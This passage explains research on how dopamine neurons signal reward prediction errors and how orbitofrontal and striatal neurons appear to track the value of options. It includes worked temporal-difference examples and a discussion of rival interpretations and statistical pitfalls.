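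When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. The monkey had nothing new to see or taste at that moment, so the dip must have depended on an expectation about when the juice would arrive. When the researchers delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again fired in a burst when it arrived. If the juice was late, their firing also dipped at the usual delivery time.

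Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed each kind of response. They fired in much the same way for a small piece of apple as for juice, but not for a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth.

Psychologists already had evidence that surprise drives learning. If food always follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, although food follows it every time. The light already predicts the food, so the food is no longer a surprise.

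### Following one drop of juice

Dayan and Montague recognised the pattern in Schultz's recordings from temporal-difference learning, a method of learning to predict reward that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. At each step, the learner calculates a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward received at this step. V(now) is the future reward the learner expected from its current situation, and V(next) is what it expects from the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a drop of juice one step away counts as nine tenths of a drop now. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

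The learner then corrects its earlier prediction:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ,

where the learning rate α is the share of the error that it corrects each time. Because V(next) stands in for all the rewards still to come, the learner can do this at every step without waiting to see how things end.

Suppose a cue appears, a pause follows, and then one drop of juice arrives. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every prediction start at zero. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so for simplicity we keep the prediction just before it at zero.

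On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction during the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause produces an error of 0.5, because the prediction goes from 0 at the cue to 0.5 at the pause. The prediction at the cue therefore rises to 0.25, and the error at the juice falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the cue produces an error for the first time.

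| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Apart from rounding, the errors in each row add up to 1. The learner can't predict when the next drop is coming until the cue appears, so each drop remains a surprise, and training changes only the timing of that surprise. If the juice doesn't arrive on the eleventh trial, the error at the time it was due is almost exactly −1, which corresponds to the dip in the firing of the monkeys' neurons. With γ at 0.9, the error at the cue would eventually settle at 0.81, because the juice is two steps away.

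According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response of dopamine neurons varies with the size of the difference between the reward and the prediction, as well as its direction. Dips in firing have less room to vary than bursts because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero.

The same error can train a policy. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, and it then has to work out which step was the mistake. Once the rat predicts reward well, its expected reward drops as soon as it takes the wrong turn, which produces a negative error. The rat can learn to repeat actions followed by positive errors and avoid those followed by negative ones.

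### Whether dopamine marks the causes of reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine supports a different kind of learning. On their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back in memory for what came before it. Suppose a tone came shortly before 80 per cent of rewards, but shortly before only 10 per cent of moments chosen at random. The difference, 0.7, is evidence that the tone causes rewards. The animal can then turn this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

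P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone).

If a reward is due 5 per cent of the time, hearing the tone raises the chance of a reward to 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 40 per cent. On this view, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning, either because the event is a reward or because it leads to one.

This account also fits Schultz's classic results, so Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests that could distinguish between the two theories. They measured dopamine release in mice in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was especially strong. In one test, mice that had never had sucrose received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest at the start and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every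 mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be learning to like it.

In another test, the researchers stopped giving sucrose after a cue. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue kept triggering dopamine release well after that. The researchers also looked for a response that moved back gradually from the reward to the cue, as the error does in the worked example. They found only that the response to the cue grew over trials, although another study had reported the gradual movement.

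The predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on how the animal divides a task into situations. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory might fit their data with some other division, but they object that it would be impossible to refute if any division could be chosen.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two accounts differently. Their mice learned that water followed an odour 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then doubled the number of rewards. Some mice got the extra water without warning, while others smelled a new odour first. In both groups, the original odour now preceded only half of the rewards, so its link to the water would weaken equally by a simple backward-looking measure.

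Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. Mice that smelled the new odour before the extra water kept licking as much after the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell by less.

The prediction-error formula can explain this through V(now), the prediction just before the odour arrives. Suppose the odour raises the prediction to 0.75. If the mouse expected nothing beforehand, the error is 0.75. If water might arrive at any moment and the prediction is already 0.3, the error is only 0.45, even though the odour is just as reliable. Announced water raises the prediction before the odour less, because it is always at least a few seconds away.

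This explanation works only if the model represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a version that left out this time predicted no change in either group. To avoid relying on a division of the task chosen by hand, they also trained small artificial networks that received only the odours and rewards. The networks learned from temporal-difference errors, developed internal states much like those in the researchers' best model, and closely matched the dopamine data.

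In defence of the causal account, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly interchangeable. Each announced reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect what the mice had learned about the original odour.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support for the prediction-error account by testing the circuit directly. In trained mice, the activity of D1 neurons in the nucleus accumbens resembles V. Campbell, Ra and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in untrained mice. If V jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0, with γ at 0.9 and no reward, the formula gives an error of 0.9 at the jump, −0.1 at each step while V stays high, and −1 at the drop. The dopamine neurons showed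 the same pattern, with a burst when the stimulation began, slightly reduced firing while it continued and a dip when it ended. So the circuit seems to carry out the subtraction even before training.

In other mice, the researchers replaced water with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. An odour presented before the stimulation gradually began to trigger dopamine release, and leaving out the stimulation caused release to dip. Both effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the causal account, points out in Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that his model also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one, so the findings do not "totally rule out" his theory.

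Namboodiri's group has found a pattern that the standard formula does not predict. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, played mice a tone before each drop of sucrose, with the drops either one minute or ten minutes apart. Mice with the short gaps needed 94 pairings on average to learn, while mice with the long gaps needed 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half of training, so nine tenths of the pairings in the first group seem to have made no difference. In the worked example, α could have been any number, and nothing in the formula makes it ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer. A prediction-error theory could include this as an extra rule, but the causal model explains it without one.

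The evidence that this circuit computes a temporal difference now seems good. It is less clear what sets the speed of learning, or why the response to random sucrose grew in untrained mice. Neither Qian's nor Campbell's experiments repeated that test. But on both accounts, dopamine helps an animal learn what leads to reward and doesn't need to specify the animal's goal.

### Learning about features that have no value

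*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) reviews studies in rats and people and concludes that dopamine signals carry information beyond value. Suppose a rat expects a chocolate drink and gets a vanilla one that it likes just as much. The reward equals the prediction, so δ is zero and the rat should learn nothing, but the studies suggest that it does learn. In one experiment cited in the review, rats learned that one neutral stimulus followed another before either was linked to reward. Suppressing the rats' dopamine neurons at the transition between the two stimuli prevented this learning.

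In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented animals with a cue after a reward. The animals learned to associate the cue with both that particular reward and its absence. Silencing dopamine neurons in the time between the reward and the cue prevented both associations from forming. Seitz and colleagues suggest that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal instead of a value signal.

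A general teaching signal need not specify what the animal should learn. Dopamine might mark that something unexpected has happened while other circuits supply the details. But at least one study that Kahnt and Schoenbaum cite reports that groups of dopamine neurons signal the content of an error. These signals would show what the animal had failed to predict, which might be something it wants or might equally be a flavour it does not care about.

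### Optimistic neurons and patient neurons

The standard formula gives a single number, but dopamine neurons do not all respond alike. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) recorded these neurons while mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of different sizes or delays. Some neurons responded more to rewards that were larger than expected, and others more to rewards that were smaller than expected.

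This difference can preserve information that an average would lose. Suppose an odour brings either one drop of water or nine, with equal probability. A prediction that adjusts equally fast after good and bad surprises settles at the average, five. One that adjusts three times as fast after good surprises settles at seven, where 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1. One that adjusts three times as fast after bad surprises settles at three. If another odour always brings five drops, all three predictions settle at five. The set of predictions therefore distinguishes the gamble from the certain reward, even though both average five drops.

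The neurons also differed in how steeply they discounted future reward. Suppose one neuron has a γ of 0.5 per second and another has a γ of 0.9. For the first, four drops in two seconds' time count as 4 × 0.5² = 1, the same as one drop now. For the second, they count as 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. The first neuron's response alone can't distinguish the large, delayed reward from the small, immediate one, but the two neurons' responses together can.

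Sousa and colleagues could work out a map of possible rewards, by size and time, from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' combined response to an odour. The map's predictions of when a reward would come correlated with the mice's behaviour as they waited. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones* adds that when rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to rewards further in the future. The more optimistic neurons still remained more optimistic than the rest.

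A separate study, *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025), also examined neurons with different time horizons. An earlier version (Masset, 2023) reported that individual neurons' discount factors were correlated across two tasks, so the differences between neurons are unlikely to be only noise.

Such a map contains much more information than a single error, but it still covers only the size and timing of rewards. It might show that a mouse can expect three drops of water in two seconds, but not where the water is or whether the mouse is trying to get it.

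### Why an error signal is not a goal

Suppose the thirsty rat has made hundreds of trips to a left well that always gives five drops. Once it sets off, it knows what is coming, so δ stays close to zero along the corridor and while it drinks, even though the rat is successfully pursuing its goal the whole time. A researcher who mistook the dopamine signal for the goal would conclude that the goal appeared at the start of the trip, or when something went wrong, and disappeared in between.

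The error in a control system measures the distance from a goal. The fly's turning signal, for example, depends on the gap between its heading and its goal direction, so the fly can use it to close that gap. The dopamine signal instead compares reward with a prediction. If the rat visits the left well after learning that it is dry, δ is zero because the rat expected no water and got none, even though it is still thirsty.

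A burst of dopamine also doesn't identify the animal's target. It could follow a cue for water on the left or for food on the right, and the monkeys' neurons responded in the same way to apple and juice. Schultz and colleagues note that an animal with only a single error signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They suggest that other brain structures distinguish between rewards.

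Changing the signal can change what an animal pursues, as in the experiment where sleeping animals received rewarding stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. When they woke, they headed for the place that cell represented. The stimulation had stopped by then, so the signal can help create a stored goal without being the goal itself.

Dopamine seems to do more than drive learning. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, a blog post whose author has since warned that it contains important errors, quotes a finding that animals without dopamine in the forebrain stop searching for food and eventually starve, though they still eat food placed in their mouths. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when researchers weaken a cue's link with reward, animals' responses to the cue follow dopamine rather than the cue's value. So dopamine may help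 determine whether an animal acts on what it has learned. Even then, its role would resemble that of thirst, which can make a rat move without determining which of two wells it goes to.

### Reward, prediction or neither

If the error is not the goal, the reward r might be. Reward is the only quantity in the formula that the learner does not have to estimate. The predictions are estimates of future reward, and the policy changes to increase it. If someone empties the left well and fills the right one, the rat will eventually go right, which suggests that it was after water and that the left well was only a means. Rats will also press a bar to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, often in preference to food or sex, which looks like pursuing reward itself as soon as they have a direct way to get it.

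But reward comes too late to guide the trip that leads to it. The rat still goes left on the first trip after someone empties the left well. Bar-pressing also doesn't show that the rat was always trying to stimulate its brain, because a rat that has never pressed the bar has no reason to look for it. The stimulation gives the rat a new goal, just as water can make it seek a particular well. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton University told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value, r.

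Learned predictions of reward are better candidates for goals, because they exist before the animal acts and can guide its choice. Schultz and colleagues built a simulated creature that sees coloured blocks, with the most reward in blue ones and the least in red. It learns a weight for each colour and values a view by how much of each colour it contains. Suppose the weight is 3 for blue and 1 for red. A view that is 60 per cent blue and 40 per cent red is worth 2.2, and one that is 20 per cent blue and 80 per cent red is worth 1.4, so the creature moves towards the bluer view. If you swap the two weights, the same views are worth 1.8 and 2.6, and it moves towards the redder one. The swap changes where the creature goes but leaves its vision and movement intact.

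Still, the weights specify what each colour is worth, and they would be the same if the creature were resting. The total prediction can also change while the goal stays the same, as when the rat's expected reward fell from a hundred drops to five over twenty trips to the same well. Changes in need can also alter behaviour without new learning, as in the model that Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reward Bases*.

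In Ward's terms, a prediction is descriptive and a goal is directive. If the left well is empty, the rat should lower its prediction, but it need not stop trying to drink. A single state could play both roles if the brain both corrected it against experience and used it to select a target. But finding that a state predicts reward would show only that it has the descriptive role.

The third possibility is that neither the reward nor the predictions are the goal. Prediction errors could have taught the monkey to reach for the lever whenever the light came on, and then faded as the juice became predictable. This might have left only a set of connections that turned the sight of the light into a reach. The monkey would be acting to get juice, but nothing in its brain would have to specify juice, so the goal would be tacit. In other cases, the brain may store the goal somewhere else. The orbitofrontal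 pattern in Basu's rats identified a particular well, which a single number for expected reward cannot do.

In general, neither reward nor the prediction of it seems to be the animal's goal. Reward helps explain how an animal came to pursue something, and predictions can help it choose what to pursue next. An experimenter might still redirect an animal by changing its predictions, without finding a separate state that specifies its goal, just as swapping two weights redirected the simulated creature.

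## Neurons whose firing tracks what an option is worth

The dopamine signal fades once an animal knows what reward is coming, but the animal still has to choose between the rewards on offer. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham suggested that people choose by working out how much each option is worth to them and comparing those values. According to WashU Medicine, the first concrete evidence of such calculations in the brain came in 2006, when Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad described neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex whose firing tracked the economic value of different juices.

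### Measuring the value of juice

Researchers infer value from choices because they can't observe it directly. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. The offers appeared to the left and right of where the monkey was looking, and it chose one by moving its eyes.

Suppose a monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice when the amounts are equal. The experimenter can offer one drop of grape against more and more apple until the monkey switches:

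| Drops of apple offered against one drop of grape | Trials on which the monkey takes the apple |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 6 | 98% |

At three drops of apple the monkey is indifferent, so one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. To estimate this exchange rate from noisy choices, researchers fit a curve such as

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp[−η(ln(a/g) − ln ρ)]),

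where a and g are the drops of apple and grape, ρ is the exchange rate, and η measures how sharply the choices switch. In this example ρ is 3 and η is 5.4. The curve also predicts choices that the monkey has not yet made. Two drops of grape are worth six drops of apple, so the monkey should usually prefer them to five drops of apple, and the curve predicts that it will do so 73 per cent of the time.

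Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, note that this method assumes that value rises in proportion to amount. The exchange rate is also specific to each monkey, and another monkey might value the two juices equally. A neuron that tracks value should therefore follow the number of drops multiplied by that monkey's exchange rate. If one drop of grape is worth three of apple, a cell that tracks the value of the chosen juice should fire equally for six drops of apple and two drops of grape.

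### Three groups of neurons

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neuron. Offer value cells fire according to the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen value cells fire according to the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. Chosen juice cells, which the researchers first called taste cells, fire at one rate when the monkey chooses one juice and at another rate when it chooses the other, whatever the amounts. This is what each kind would track in the example, with values measured in drops of apple:

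| Offer | Value of apple offer | Value of grape offer | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 2 | 3 | 3 | grape |
| 2 grape or 2 apple | 2 | 6 | 6 | grape |
| 1 grape or 4 apple | 4 | 3 | 4 | apple |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 6 | 3 | 6 | apple |

These quantities explained the neurons' activity significantly better than many others the researchers tried, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between their values. The difference may matter more in other tasks. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. Many orbitofrontal neurons encoded the difference in value once the second option appeared.

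In the juice experiment, offer value cells fired the same way whichever side the juice appeared on, and chosen value cells fired the same way whether the monkey had to look left or right to get it. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the cells were preparing an eye movement.

If the cells track value, making an option less attractive in any way should change their firing in the same direction as reducing its amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review several experiments that fit this prediction. In one, a longer wait for juice changed orbitofrontal firing in the opposite direction from a larger amount of juice. In another, male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal activity followed the rate at which they traded juice for pictures.

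A change in the monkey's appetite is a better test, because the juice itself stays the same. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, had monkeys choose between options that each combined two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, their choices showed that one reward was losing its appeal faster than the other. The responses of orbitofrontal neurons also fell more for that reward. Neurons that responded only to the taste or amount of a reward would not have done this.

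### When the response depends on the alternative

Seven years before Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's experiment, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons whose firing seemed to track something less stable than value. They gave monkeys raisins, small pieces of apple and sweetened cereal. In separate choice trials, the monkeys chose raisins over apple, apple over cereal, and raisins over cereal 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

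During the recordings, a picture showed the monkey which food was coming and which lever to touch to get it, so the monkey had no choice to make. Each block of trials used only two foods. When the foods were raisins and apple, one neuron fired before the monkey got a raisin but not before it got apple, yet the same neuron fired before apple when the other food was cereal. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between foods, 40 depended on the pairing, with 27 firing more for the food the monkey preferred and 13 firing more for the other one. The remaining 25 responded almost only to either raisins or cereal, whatever the pairing.

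Tremblay and Schultz interpreted this as a record of relative preference. They suggested that it would let neurons specify an animal's goals in far more situations than if each neuron were tied to the physical properties of one food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai prefer another interpretation, in which the neurons encode value on a scale that adjusts to the range on offer. If a cell can fire at up to r_max spikes per second, its rate for an option of value v would be

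r = r_max (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values in the current block.

Suppose a raisin is worth 3, a piece of apple 2 and a piece of cereal 1. The cell is silent for apple in a block with raisins, where apple has the lowest value, and fires as fast as it can for apple in a block with cereal, where apple has the highest. A cell whose firing depended only on which food was better would respond the same way, so an experiment with two foods per block cannot distinguish the two interpretations.

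Three options could show whether a neuron's firing rescales to the range of values available or only reflects their ranking. If the options are worth 1, 2 and 9, the neuron would fire at an eighth of its maximum rate for the middle option under rescaling, and at half under ranking. Later recordings favour rescaling. Offer value cells fire in proportion to value, and *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that the slope is inversely proportional to the range of values available. These cells also use the same range of firing rates whether or not the animal prefers the juice whose value they track, which would be odd if they recorded preference.

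Rescaling seems to conflict with another finding by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, that a cell tracking the value of apple juice responds to it the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. They call this menu invariance. It could explain why choices are usually transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If one drop of grape is worth three of apple, and one of apple is worth two of water, then one of grape should be worth six of water. A monkey could prefer water to grape only if a drink's value changed with the alternative.

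The two findings are compatible because rescaling takes time. It begins within a single trial, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that it takes at least 10 to 20 trials to finish. The cells therefore adjust to the range of recent offers, not just to the other item on the current trial. Tremblay and Schultz used the same two foods for a whole block, which gave the neurons time to adjust.

Rescaling also makes the cells harder to read. Suppose a cell fires at up to 12 spikes per second, and the largest apple offer goes up from three drops to six. Each drop now adds two spikes per second instead of four. If the rest of the brain only compared firing rates, the monkey would treat apple juice as half as valuable. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* finds that changing the range does not change monkeys' preferences, so the brain must correct for the rescaling somewhere.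 A researcher's decoder would have to do the same, or it would misread the value of apple juice whenever the range changed.

### Slow drift and false value neurons

Researchers have reported another kind of value neuron in the striatum. These neurons would track the value of an action, such as going left. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the chance of reward from each changes between blocks of trials. Each time the animal takes an action, the researchers update their estimate of its value:

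Q ← Q + α(R − Q),

where R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it did not, and α is the learning rate. They then look for neurons whose firing is correlated with the value of exactly one action. Several prominent studies found that between 10 and 40 per cent of striatal neurons met this standard.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that neurons can pass the usual statistical tests for value coding without tracking value. These tests treat every trial as independent evidence. But the estimated value changes slowly because the animal learns gradually, and a neuron's firing can also drift slowly for unrelated reasons. Two slowly drifting quantities will often rise or fall together by coincidence.

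A standard approximation shows how serious this is. If a and b are the correlations between one trial and the next for the value and the firing rate, then n trials provide only about as much evidence as

n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With a and b both at 0.9, 200 trials are equivalent to about 21. A test that assumes 200 independent trials accepts any correlation above 0.14, although with 21 it should require about 0.43. Roughly half of all unrelated neurons would pass a test that is supposed to let through 5 per cent.

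Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, and matched them with action values from a separate simulation. The standard analysis classified 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons. It detected the same percentage of simulated neurons that did track an action's value, so it could not distinguish the two populations.

The researchers then tried real recordings, again pairing them with values from simulated sessions that had nothing to do with the animals:

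| Recording | Neurons that appeared to track an unrelated action value |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% of 89 |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% of 39 |
| Basal ganglia of rats (the striatum and connected structures) | 43% |

The anaesthetised rats were not choosing anything. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of false results, and it makes them more common for neurons whose firing rate wanders at random.

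One solution is to check whether a neuron's firing matches the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the share of neurons that appeared to track value fell from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. But in the simulations, the test found only 29 per cent of the true action-value neurons.

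They also objected that a neuron might track the animal's policy, in this case its tendency to go left, rather than the value of an action. That tendency usually rises with the value of going left and falls with the value of going right. If noise hides one of these two correlations, the neuron will look as if it tracks the value of a single action. An animal might also have such a tendency without calculating any values. In one of their simulations, rewards adjusted the connections between neurons directly, and 43 per cent of the neurons still passed the test for action values.

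Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a new analysis of recordings from several brain regions in 27 rats. They used four methods that kept false results to about 5 per cent in simulations. With three of these, they found significantly more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth, a comparison with other sessions, gave lower numbers, but they were still above chance in several regions, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

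Shin and colleagues argue that this last test can be too strict. In their experiments, the better side switched at the start of each new block, and blocks were similar in length. Values in two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions, so a real value neuron's firing could match the values from the wrong session almost as well as those from its own.

Their answer to the policy objection is less decisive. They used the difference between the two action values as a proxy for policy, and the sum as a proxy for how good the situation was overall. Depending on the region, 13 to 43 per cent of the apparent action-value neurons were also correlated with the difference, and 26 to 63 per cent with the sum. So the value signals in most of these regions are probably more than an artefact of drift, but at most 23 per cent of the apparent action-value neurons were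 related only to the value of an action.

The juice experiments are less vulnerable to drift. The amounts on offer change from one trial to the next, and the monkey can see them, so it does not have to learn each option's value slowly. Tremblay and Schultz's main finding is also less vulnerable, because their two foods alternated at random within each block, and a gradual change in a neuron's firing would have affected its response to both.

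### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

Padoa-Schioppa's group later tested whether these signals affect choices by passing small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys. A current drives all the neurons near the electrode, including offer value cells for both juices. Because of rescaling, the effects on the two juices need not cancel out.

Suppose the offer value cells for each juice use the same range of firing rates, Δr, to cover the range of values on offer, ΔV. An extra spike per second then adds ΔV/Δr to the apparent value of the juice. If the current adds δ spikes per second to both groups, it should favour grape over apple by

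δ(ΔV_grape − ΔV_apple) / Δr.

For example, the grape offers might span nine units of value and the apple offers three, while the cells' firing spans 12 spikes per second for each juice. A current that adds two spikes per second would then raise the apparent value of grape by 1.5 units and that of apple by 0.5, so the monkey should choose grape more often. If apple had the wider range, the same current should make the monkey choose apple more often.

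The monkeys' choices shifted as predicted. Across 96 sessions with a current of 50 microamps, the change in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the two ranges (r was at least 0.34). In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers left the electrode in place and offered the same two juices but changed the amounts. The bias generally moved with the ranges, so it did not depend only on which cells were near the electrode.

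This is strong evidence that the brain uses these signals to choose, because we would not expect a current that merely distracted the monkeys to bias them towards the juice with the wider range. However, the correlation was 0.34, so the ranges accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the bias between sessions.

Currents of 100 microamps or more instead made choices more variable. When the juices appeared one after the other, these currents also biased the monkeys against whichever juice was on offer during the stimulation. The researchers concluded that strong currents disrupted both the calculation of values and the comparison between them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison, without changing the values of the offers.

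### Silencing it in rats and mice

Stimulation shows that a region can influence choices, but not that choices depend on it. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues tested for this dependence in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* by adapting the juice task for rats. Six rats chose between flavoured food pellets, such as banana and bacon. Each of two touchscreens showed a symbol whose shape indicated the flavour and whose number of segments indicated how many pellets the rat would get. On half of the trials, the researchers used light to silence neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen.

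The silencing made almost no difference. On average, rats were indifferent between one pellet of their preferred flavour and 1.649 pellets of the other with the light off, and 1.65 with it on. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices did not become more variable, and their preferences among three flavours remained as consistent as before. In an earlier experiment, Gardner's group had silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex with the same result.

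According to the published reviews, eLife at first rejected the paper. The negative result is informative only if the silencing worked, and one reviewer thought the rats had been tested too soon after surgery for enough of the light-sensitive protein to build up. Gardner and colleagues replied that silencing began seven to eight weeks after surgery, not two to three, and had no effect in the early, middle or late part of the eight weeks of testing. The editors accepted that the objection rested on a misunderstanding and invited them to resubmit.

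The researchers also had direct evidence that the silencing worked. Light suppressed the firing of neurons in brain slices from three of the rats. In a separate test, four rats pressed a lever for pellets that required more and more presses, and they gave up sooner when the researchers silenced the region. The same reviewer noted that this effect was small, about two trials, and asked whether anything had ever been shown to shift the indifference point. The question matters because an experiment can rule out an effect only if its measure would reveal one.

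In mice, silencing did affect choice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020; senior author Padoa-Schioppa) describes silencing the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices. The exchange rate between the juices changed erratically, and the choices became more variable. In Gardner and colleagues' rats, turning on the light neither changed the average preference nor increased how far each set of preferences moved. The second measurement matters because erratic changes could cancel out in an average.

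Evidence from permanent damage mostly supports a role for the orbitofrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which people with orbitofrontal damage made intransitive choices between foods more often than other people. In monkeys, damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex leaves basic food preferences intact but impairs choices in which the animal must consider that it has already eaten its fill of one food.

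Gardner and colleagues conclude that several circuits can support economic choice in parallel, and that well-trained rats may not need the orbitofrontal cortex for familiar choices. This can explain both their result and the stimulation result, because a signal can affect a choice even when other circuits could have made that choice without it. It does not fully explain why the results differ between mice and rats. The cause may be the species, the amount of training or the exact area that the researchers silenced.

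### A map of the task

Geoffrey Schoenbaum, the senior author of the rat study, has helped develop a rival view that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks where an animal is in a task, especially when the animal cannot tell from what it sees. If a rat gets water only by alternating between two wells, for example, it has to remember which well it visited last, because the fork in the maze looks the same on every trip. A useful map of the task would have separate entries for "at the fork after going left" and "at the fork after going right".

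Neurons that encode such a map would often appear to encode value. Expected future reward, V(s), depends on the situation s, so the firing of a cell that is active just before a large reward will correlate with value even if the cell only marks a stage of the task. To separate the two accounts, researchers need situations that differ but have the same value. In Basu's rats, the orbitofrontal pattern differed between wells that gave water, which is hard to explain by value alone.

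Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss two other findings that seem to favour a map. In one experiment, monkeys had to look at the same target as on the previous trial or switch to the other one, depending on an instruction. At the end of each trial, orbitofrontal activity varied with the target the monkey had just chosen, which it needed to remember for the next trial. In the other experiment, monkeys played rock-paper-scissors against a computer. After each round they saw what rewards the other two options would have brought, and some orbitofrontal neurons encoded these missed rewards.

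Padoa-Schioppa and Cai interpret the signal for the chosen target as the identity of a chosen good, like the signal in chosen juice cells. They propose that the region's primary function is to compute the identities and values of goods whenever these matter to the animal, even when it has no choice to make. But if a target on a screen can count as a good, this theory comes close to the idea of a task map. The main remaining disagreement is whether the region also computes a separate quantity for value.

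Experiments that changed orbitofrontal activity support different accounts. When Gardner's group silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, rats stopped adjusting their behaviour after a food lost its value, but they still made normal choices between pellets. A task map can explain both results. To adjust, a rat has to work out that a familiar cue now leads to something it no longer wants, but after long training it can respond to the symbols for pellets without working anything out. However, a task map doesn't obviously explain why electrical stimulation should bias choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, while the value account predicts this effect. The region may well both track value and map the task.

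Newer recordings have not settled the question. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, orbitofrontal activity changed more than hippocampal activity as rats learned new food sites. This result fits either account, because a new food site becomes valuable and also changes the structure of the task.

### A goal or a way of choosing between goals

Even if orbitofrontal neurons do encode value, a value signal on its own does not specify what the animal is after. A chosen value cell fires at the same rate whether the monkey is about to get six drops of apple juice or two drops of grape, if the monkey values them equally. An offer value cell for apple responds in the same way whether the monkey takes the apple juice or turns it down. You could use the offer value cells for both juices to predict which one the monkey will probably choose, but their firing reflects how much each offer is worth to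 the monkey, not what the monkey is trying to get.

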